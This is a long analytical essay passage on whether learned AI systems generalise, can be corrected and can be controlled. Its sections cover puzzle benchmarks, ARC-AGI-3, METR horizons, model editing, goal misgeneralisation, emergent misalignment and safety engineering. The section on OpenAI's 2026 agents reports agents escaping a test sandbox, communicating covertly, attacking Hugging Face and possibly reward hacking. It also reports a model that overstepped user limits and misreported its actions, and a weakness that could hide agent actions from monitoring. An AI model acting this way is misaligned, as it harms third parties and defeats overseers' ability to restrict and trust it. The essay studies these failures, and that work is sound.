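In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested commercial reasoning models on puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks it takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better than ordinary models at medium lengths, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero beyond some length. For the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Giving the models the solution procedure did not help.

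Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were reaching their output limits and that some puzzles had no solution. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later described the reply as a joke full of errors, but its point about unsolvable puzzles was correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those cases and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

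The objection about room to write is weaker. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move. It also shows the chance of a perfect solution if each move has the same independent chance of being right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the final list | All moves right, at 99% each | All moves right, at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
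| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically 0% | 2% |

Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens, so a list of moves for eight disks would have fitted easily. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40, long before the end.

The last two columns suggest that the collapse comes partly from errors accumulating over more moves. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a small, steady error rate per move will look like a sudden collapse. But the error rate must also rise with the number of disks, because a model that usually makes its first mistake around move 40 should fail roughly half of the five-disk puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies a similar model of accumulating errors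 to the same four kinds of puzzle, and adds the number of available moves and the locality of each move as causes of difficulty.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting from the current position. The model still struggled with about eight disks or more, which is further evidence that lack of space was not the main problem. It did much better at River Crossing. Claude had failed with three pairs, a puzzle of 11 moves, and Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contained few examples. Gemini solved that case easily, and took 100 pairs across when the boat held four. Its hardest cases were four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

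The River Crossing result was therefore out of date within months, which fits a broader pattern. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a reply to the Apple paper, points out that many faults in earlier language models became less severe as the models grew.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were right, though he ran few trials. Programming textbooks often use this puzzle as an exercise, so the result is weak evidence of reasoning about anything new. But Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots can run code. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to study reasoning and that a tool would hide its faults. Both positions are reasonable, but premise (3) is about how systems perform in use, so the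 tools count in judging it.

What happens after a mistake also matters to the critics' argument. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle and then an illegal one. It made 40 more invalid moves and then reported that the puzzle was solved. This supports premise (4). But the Apple researchers noticed that reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached the length at which the models failed, even though they were well below their output limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest this may mean that a model has implicitly recognised an infeasible task. If they are right, an operator might be able to use the shorter chains as a warning.

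### Games with undisclosed rules

In all these puzzles, the researchers gave the models the rules. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of general intelligence, wanted tasks that make the player work out the rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced hundreds of "never-before-seen interactive environments" for the third version of its test, ARC-AGI-3. Each is a small turn-based game without instructions or a stated goal, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, so a score of 50% does not mean that the player won half the games.

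The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on games that were not public, depending on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

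| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, Astra scored 34 points higher without any extra effort than it did at its best on the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had found something similar in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

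The Standard harness is the right one for comparing models from different companies. Sol scored 7.8% on it and Astra scored 62.7%, a large gain but much smaller than the widely repeated one from 7.8% to 99.9%. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to premise (3), because commercial products usually keep this kind of memory, and so do people.

The gap between the two figures also gives the critics some support. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness both deprives them of information and makes them work in an unfamiliar way. Astra coped far better with new games than with this change to its memory. Anyone who builds a product on such a model could also withhold its earlier reasoning without realising how much this matters.

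Astra's play, as ARC Prize describes it, is hard to explain as mere imitation. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a compact notation of its own. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze with guards, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Launchbury had attributed explanatory models of the world only to DARPA's third wave.

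### Could Astra have practised for the test?

ARC Prize hid the games it used for scoring, but anyone can play 25 public games in the same format. A company could generate thousands of similar games and use them for reinforcement learning. The hidden games would then be new examples from a familiar distribution, and success on them would show only generalisation within that distribution, which nobody disputes. Only OpenAI knows how much of this kind of training Astra received.

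Some evidence suggests that practice on the public games alone would not be enough. ARC Prize says that one entrant in its open competition on the same test reported that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. OpenAI also mentions that Sol completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ends. This is weak evidence, because it is a single success in the sequel to a well-known game.

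The history of the series raises more doubt. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 had done remarkably well on the first version in late 2024, and concluded that progress had required more than scaling up the older kind of deep learning. Yet when the format changed in 2026, the best models started near zero. Poor memory in the harness explains part of this, but OpenAI's better settings only tripled Sol's score. Rapid improvement after the format became known could come from models getting better at unfamiliar tasks in general, from developers making this kind of task familiar, or both.

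Even on the less favourable reading, Astra learned something useful. It had to discover the rules of each hidden game by playing it, and practice on other games could at most have taught it how to look for them. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who finished them. These results do not show that Astra can handle every kind of unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and that it does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. A stronger test would use a new format announced only after the model had finished training.

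### Long tasks and small error rates

A model that usually succeeds at new tasks may still fail too often to work unsupervised, because small chances of error at each step add up over a long job, as they did in the puzzles. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time. With 99% success on each step, it completes the job 82% of the time.

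METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. In METR's original report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes.

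These two points are enough to fix the curve, which is a logistic function of the logarithm of the task's length. For a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, it works out at roughly

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + t/60}.$$

Setting this to 99% gives $t = 60/99$, or about 36 seconds. This estimate extrapolates the fitted curve a long way, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance on work where one failure in a hundred is too many.

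The figures also allow a rough check on the assumption that errors are independent. If an hour-long task were four independent quarter-hour tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, the model would complete it 41% of the time. The measured rate was 50%, so the assumption gave a slightly low estimate here. Models can correct some of their own mistakes, and some tasks are easy throughout.

Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet can complete longer tasks. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. Reliability has improved too. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the same month that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. Scale and better training have therefore helped with the problem of accumulating errors, but the tasks a model can complete almost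 every time are still far shorter than its 50% horizon.

Success rates leave out much of what an engineer would want to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on practice in safety-critical industries to divide the reliability of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by taking actions, into four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent behaves the same way when someone repeats the task under identical conditions.
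- **Robustness:** whether its performance declines gradually or abruptly when conditions change.
- **Predictability:** whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how serious the consequences are when it does fail.

It argues that better capability does not automatically improve these qualities, so each needs its own tests. Consistency is one example. Suppose that two agents both complete 80% of tasks. One always fails on the same fifth of them, while the other has a 20% chance of failing each time it attempts any task. If every task is run five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 80% of the tasks, and the second on only about 33% ($0.8^5$). Both get the same ordinary score, but users of the first agent can learn which jobs to keep for themselves.

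### How much of the argument remains

Scale hasn't changed premise (1), but it has made the premise harder to apply. A hospital can find out which scanners produced the images its network was trained on, while a company that uses a commercial language model can't tell which requests lie outside the training data.

Scale has weakened premise (2) for tasks that people write about often, and because of it the first half of premise (3) no longer holds as a general rule. Performance does not always fall on new problems, and several of the failures that critics reported in 2024 and 2025 disappeared in the next generation of models. The second half of (3) is better supported. Success on the first version of ARC-AGI did not predict how badly models would start on the third, and a model's score in one harness does not predict its score in another.

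As models improve, users give them longer jobs, and the acceptable error rate per step shrinks in proportion. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of 20-step jobs, but it needs to get each step right 99.9% of the time to do as well on 200-step jobs. Longer jobs also give an agent more opportunities to exceed its authority, and a test that records only whether the agent finished the job would count it as a success even if the agent had done so.

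## Controllability

When an agent finishes its job by exceeding its authority, the failure is one of control rather than skill. It falls under premise (5), which holds that the makers of a learned system cannot dependably correct or restrict it. The word "uncontrollable" covers at least four claims, and the critics have argued for some more than others.

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can predict the system's behaviour | Zhang Bo's project, in Xinhua's account, and Wu Jiangxing |
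| Nobody can find the cause of a fault | Wang Lihong, who blames the opacity of deep learning |
| Correcting one fault causes others | Zheng, Liu and colleagues, who call it "catastrophic forgetting" |
| Nobody can restrict or stop the system | None of them outright, though Wang mentioned models that broke out of tests |

Zhang and Launchbury were mostly describing systems that return a label or a score. A hospital that distrusts such a system can ignore it or switch it off. Restricting and stopping models became a serious problem only when companies gave them tools and let them act.

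### Why corrections have side effects

In a hand-written program, an engineer can often repair a fault by changing one rule. A network has no separate rule for each case, because every weight contributes to many answers.

For example, a very simple spam filter might add up a weight for each word in a message and block the message if the total exceeds 1. Suppose "overdue" and "invoice" each have a weight of 0.6 and "urgent" has a weight of 0.5. The filter wrongly blocks a genuine message about an overdue invoice, which scores 1.2. Training on the correct label lowers the weights of "overdue" and "invoice" by 0.2 each, so the message now scores 0.8 and gets through. But a scam about an urgent invoice, which used to score 1.1, now scores 0.9 and also gets through.

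In general, write each message as a list $x$ with a 1 for every word it contains and a 0 for every other word. A correction that lowers the weights of the words in $x$ by $\eta$ changes the score of another message $x'$ by

$$-\eta\,(x \cdot x'),$$

where $x \cdot x'$ is the number of words they share. Without this overlap, training would be useless, because a correction would never help with any message except the one that prompted it. In a deep network, the effect of a small correction depends on how far the outputs for the two inputs respond to the same weights, which nobody can tell by looking at the inputs. Engineers can mix old examples into the new training data, but this only protects abilities that the old examples cover.

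For language models, researchers count the damage in negative flips, questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{number right before and wrong after}}{\text{number right before}}.$$

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such losses in six families of models that judged whether documents were relevant to a search. With one of the prompts tested, the upgrade from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, and the rate for going back from 3.1 to 3 was 21.8%. If both figures are shares of what the replaced model got right, then for every 1,000 correct judgments by Llama 3, the new version lost 67 and gained about 260. Llama 3.1 was clearly the better model, but a product built around those 67 cases would have failed after the upgrade. The regression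 rates depended on the prompt and gradually declined as the models matured.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals available when a model answers could improve predictions of which answers will flip after a version update. Each model always gave its most probable answer, so random sampling could not cause a flip. No signal worked universally. This fairly directly supports the claim about prediction, but only for single answers. A company can still measure the overall flip rate on its own cases before it switches.

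### Editing single facts

Model editing is meant to avoid the side effects of retraining. Engineers make a small, targeted change, for example so that a model names a company's new head instead of the old one, and hope that everything else stays the same.

*Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) applied a series of edits to code-writing models to teach them changes in the software libraries they use. *ManiEdit* (2026) and *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) each compared a new editing method with older ones. All three papers also tested abilities that the edits should not have changed.

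| Test | Editing method | Unrelated abilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Code models, successive edits | ROME, MEMIT and two others | Almost entirely lost |
| Code models, successive edits | GRACE | 81–95% of tasks solved within five attempts |
| *ManiEdit*, three language tasks | AnyEdit and RECT | Near-zero accuracy after 100 edits |
| *ManiEdit*, three language tasks | ManiEdit | Within 1–2% of the original after 500 edits |
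| *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, thousands of facts at once | MEMIT and AlphaEdit | Substantial losses |
| *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, 10,000 facts at once | Latent Knowledge Scalpel | Nearly all kept |

So serious side effects are common but not inevitable. The good results call for some caution, because in two of the three tests the researchers' own method did best. *FisherEdit* (2026) also favors its own method. It reports that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000, while rival methods did worse, including AlphaEdit, which other researchers had designed to protect unrelated abilities. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) also found that leading methods had limited practical effect under realistic conditions, so some edits cause damage without achieving much.

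GRACE did well on the code models partly because it stores its corrections separately and leaves the network's original weights alone. Corrections that affect little else are safe, but they may not repair other instances of the same fault, and GRACE's carried over less than an engineer would want. On new tasks that called for the changed libraries, it solved 52–58%, compared with 100% before the changes. On these tasks, too, most other methods fell to nearly zero.

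### An agent that ran past the coin

A system trained on the right examples with the right reward can still learn the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a network by reinforcement learning, with 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied, so the network could not memorise a route, but the coin was always at the far right.

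The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its skill carried over to the new setting without its aim. "Poor generalisation" is too broad a term for this failure, because it would also describe an agent that could no longer get past the obstacles.

An ordinary score would also hide the difference. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that only runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. Someone who saw only the 59% might conclude that the agent had become less skilled and train it more on jumping.

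Talk of an agent's "aim" can suggest more than the experiment shows. Langosco and colleagues define the term by comparing two explanations of a sequence of moves, $\tau$. One treats the moves as directed at some target $R$, and the other treats them as the output of a fixed rule $d$ with no target:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

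Here $\eta$ is how plausible each target or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns little reward in the new setting while $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The researchers could do this calculation on a small grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the target's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The sums quickly become intractable for larger problems, so in CoinRun the researchers inferred the agent's aim from its behaviour.

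The cause is the same as for shortcuts and underspecification. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. In another experiment, the reward during training was a yellow line, and the researchers then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

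The fault was easy to repair once the researchers knew about it, but as with cows on beaches, the difficulty is knowing what to vary. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Even in this small system, the fault was in more than one place. The training method uses one part of the network to choose moves and another to estimate future reward. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin usually was in training, but the agent ran on through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so correcting the estimate alone might not have corrected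 the behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can do much more harm when it pursues the wrong goal. They overstate the contrast when they say that a loss of skill causes only accidents, since some accidents kill people. But their argument exposes a weakness in the engineers' appeal to scale. More varied training makes skills carry over to new problems, but the agent will keep the intended goal only if training also separates that goal from everything that usually accompanies it.

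### Emergent misalignment

Networks can generalise too much, although critics usually complain that they generalise too little. Jan Betley and colleagues came across an example in 2025, when they fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on computer code with security holes. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the model then became broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers did not intend, on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views that had nothing to do with code. The model could still refuse directly harmful requests, so the training had not simply switched off its safeguards.

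Other researchers got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in three families of models, and a very small change to the weights was enough to produce it. One experiment used a single rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a table of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

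The effect is real but easy to overstate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad "yet uneven" because it varies widely between questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a fine-tuned model's overall safety score combines faults the model already had, faults in the subject of the new training, and faults that spread to other subjects. To separate them, the paper compares each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning and with one given matching but harmless training.

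Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads so far. One group found "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that separate its responses when told to be evil from its responses when told to be kind. The group reported that narrow training moves a model along these directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations treat the model as a person and depend on subjective definitions. It proposes explaining the effect as generalisation from data, by measuring how similarly the original model processes the training examples and the later questions.

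That would make emergent misalignment a large version of the spam filter's problem, with an overlap that people do not see. The results of Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fit this. Fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity in overlapping directions for the training examples and the test questions. The original model's internal response to a question could also help predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. So the spread is partly predictable, at least for questions that someone thinks to test.

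One of the engineers' remedies is to penalise changes in the model's answers on other subjects during fine-tuning. But developers who correct a model in one area now have a reason to test its behaviour in areas that seem unrelated, and they cannot list all such areas.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that an error had made impossible. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended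 by-product of trying to solve the test. It had switched off certain safeguards for the test to measure the models' full ability.

Distribution shift is a possible explanation for this, but it has not been established as the cause. An impossible task with fewer safeguards may well have been unlike most of the agents' training. But OpenAI also reports that agents had communicated in unexpected ways in May, and it lists reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, among its lessons from the incident. Reward hacking differs from goal misgeneralisation because the CoinRun agent scored badly by the standard it was trained on, while OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score. If the training had rewarded similar tricks, the agents would have been generalising from it quite accurately.

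Nobody has settled this in public. METR wants independent investigators to have access to the models and their training data so they can trace such misbehaviour to its origins in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

In a second case, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set and at explaining truthfully what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there’s a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

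This looks like a side effect of training the model to be more persistent, though OpenAI has not confirmed that and said it would investigate what caused the regression. The tests revealed the fault before the public release, but OpenAI announced the decision without explaining the fault's cause. That supports Wang's point about finding causes, though faults are not always so hard to trace. DeGrave's team traced much of the behaviour of its COVID-19 networks to markers on the X-rays, and researchers have recently found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces inside language models.

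### Pauses, withheld releases and limited access

Defenders can reply that OpenAI stayed in control throughout. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

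These controls count heavily against the claim that nobody can stop such a system, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. The pauses were expensive for OpenAI, so they show some willingness to use the controls as well as the ability.

But an operator has to notice a problem before stopping it. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI has admitted early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response". METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why so many ended at once. The attack's end is therefore poor evidence that anyone was in control of it.

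OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This would cut the delay from several days to an hour, but the monitoring is estimated to require 20% more computing for the activity it watches. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported finding a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

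OpenAI has been less successful at restricting its models than at stopping them. Both the July attack and the September pause began when a model got past a limit on its access. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from its faults but did not correct them. OpenAI's models are controllable in the sense that the company can stop them. Its own account of 2026 is evidence against calling them controllable if the word also means that the company can predict what they will do, keep them within set limits and repair a fault without causing another.

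The ability to stop a model also depends on who has its weights. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that anyone can download, fine-tune and run on private computers. The models' developers cannot pause or recall those copies.

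## Safety engineering with undependable parts

OpenAI could stop its agents without understanding them, because the off switch was outside the model. The engineers extend this idea in their main reply to conclusion (6), the claim that a learned system is unsafe wherever errors are serious. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system, which can be more dependable than any of its parts.

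Kang and Shaw (2024) make this case in "tl;dr: Chill, y'all: AI Will Not Devour SE" (SE is software engineering). They accept that machine-learning components seem unreliable, partly because nobody has specified exactly what they should do. But software engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts, using redundancy, run-time checks, firewalls and similar methods. Kang and Shaw expect engineers to adapt these methods to learned components. They also cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems.

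The 3% figure supports the view that engineers should look at the whole system, but it isn't reassuring about learned components. In these components, training data take the place of many of the requirements that someone could read and check for mistakes in an ordinary program.

### Restricting where the system operates

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The designers of a driverless shuttle might allow only certain streets, in daylight, without snow, below 30 km/h. They then collect training and test data that cover those conditions, and design the shuttle to detect when it is about to leave them and respond safely, for example by pulling over. The engineers thus reply to premise (2) by restricting the conditions the system meets until they resemble its training data.

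The method works only if the designers describe the conditions correctly. Kang and Shaw give the example of a Lufthansa aircraft that overran a runway in 1993, killing two people. Its software, none of which was learned, used wheel speed to determine whether the plane was on the ground and could use reverse thrust. The wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway, so they did not turn as the designers had assumed they would.

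Designers of learned systems can make this mistake in more ways, because they often don't know which conditions affect the network's output. A domain of "adult chest X-rays" would have included all the hospitals in the pneumonia study, although the network could distinguish the hospitals and used the difference in its predictions. An operational design domain also doesn't fix how common each permitted condition is. If it allows both day and night, a rise in the share of night images can raise the error rate even when every image is within the domain. Engineers therefore need separate test results for each condition and for combinations of conditions.

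### Redundancy and common causes

In a redundant system, two or more channels do the same job. Suppose either of two channels can apply the brakes, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, which happens once in a million demands ($0.001^2$) if the failures are independent.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. With $p$ for the failure rate of one channel and $\beta$ for the share of failures with a common cause, the system fails with probability

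$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 = 0.0001 + 0.00000081.$$

That is about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as before. Adding a third channel would hardly help if the common cause disabled it too, because the first term would stay the same.

Engineers would struggle to find out by testing which of these figures is right. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $p$, they need about $3/p$ demands in a row without a failure, which is 3,000 for one channel but 3 million for the pair. Anyone who tests only the separate channels and then claims one failure in a million is assuming that the channels fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify this assumption at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

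At lower reliability, an experiment can test whether separately written programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities independently write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all of them on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

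The programs were very good, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, when the separate failure rates imply only about 127 such cases if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's counts also give the averages for a single program and for a pair:

| | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Both programs in a pair, if failures were independent | 0.4 |
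| Both programs in a pair, as observed | 13 |

A pair therefore failed together about 36 times as often as it would have if the programs' failures were independent, but far less often than a single program failed. Redundancy helped a great deal, though anyone who assumed independence would have badly overestimated its benefit.

Some students made the same mistakes without copying each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also warn that their result concerns one small program and doesn't show that the method never works.

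*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that interest in the method has revived now that language models can write programs cheaply. But programs written by the same model all come from the same training data, so they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

The same concern applies to redundant neural networks. If two networks learned from the same X-rays, they may have learned the same shortcut. Even if they make their mistakes separately, a shift in the data affects both at once. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a network fails under conditions $x$, and suppose that two such networks fail independently under any given conditions. Then

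$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance is zero only if all conditions are equally difficult. Suppose that 99% of demands come under familiar conditions, where each network fails once in 10,000 times, and 1% under unfamiliar ones, where each fails nine times in 100. Each network still fails about once in 1,000 demands overall, but both fail together about once in 12,000. The shift to unfamiliar conditions makes both networks more likely to fail at the same time, even though they have no fault in common.

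Networks that differ only in their random seeds are therefore poor substitutes for independent channels. D'Amour's copies all did badly on the same unfamiliar photographs. A camera and a radar are a better pair, since darkness affects only the camera. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for causes that could disable several parts and change the design to remove those causes, rather than relying on chance to make parts fail separately.

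Engineers can also use a second channel only to detect trouble. Knight and Leveson describe the wing flap and slat controls on the Airbus A310, where two different programs ran on separate processors. If their outputs differed too much for too long, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither system had to identify the correct program, but both needed a safe response to a disagreement.

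### A simple controller in reserve

A learned controller can have a backup that is much simpler than itself. The usual design works like this:

1. The learned controller normally runs the system.
2. A simple backup controller, which engineers have proved correct, can bring the system to a safe state.
3. A run-time monitor checks, many times a second, whether the backup would still have enough time to do this if it took over at the next check.
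4. If the answer is no, the backup takes over now.

Take a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at speed $v$. Let $t$ be the longest time before the brakes can act, including the wait for the next check. In that time the learned controller might do the worst thing possible, which is to accelerate at the maximum rate $b$. The brakes then slow the vehicle at rate $a$. It stops within

$$d = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2 + \frac{(v + bt)^2}{2a}.$$

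At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with $t = 0.2$ seconds, $b = 3$ and $a = 5$ metres per second squared, $d$ is 13.3 metres. The monitor must apply the brakes while the obstacle is at least that far away.

The formula uses only one fact about the learned controller, its maximum acceleration. The vehicle would still stop if the controller had learned a shortcut, pursued the wrong goal or responded to an adversarial example. The monitor also does not use the network's confidence, so it avoids part of the problem in premise (4). The design addresses restriction and stopping in premise (5), but not repair.

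However, the formula also depends on the strength of the brakes and the distance to the obstacle. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 24.5 metres to stop. The monitor must either detect wet roads or always use the wet-road figure. If it always uses that figure, it will brake hard on dry roads for obstacles that the learned controller could easily have handled.

The design also needs a safe state and a simple way to reach it. A train can reach one by stopping, which an aircraft in flight can't do. No simple program can take over from a chatbot halfway through a legal opinion. OpenAI's new monitoring of its agents is similar to this design, but its backup is its staff, who are much slower.

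### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range, while testing checks only some of those inputs. Its best-known use on neural networks involves ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The developers had computed the right advice and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 small networks that took up less than 3 megabytes in total.

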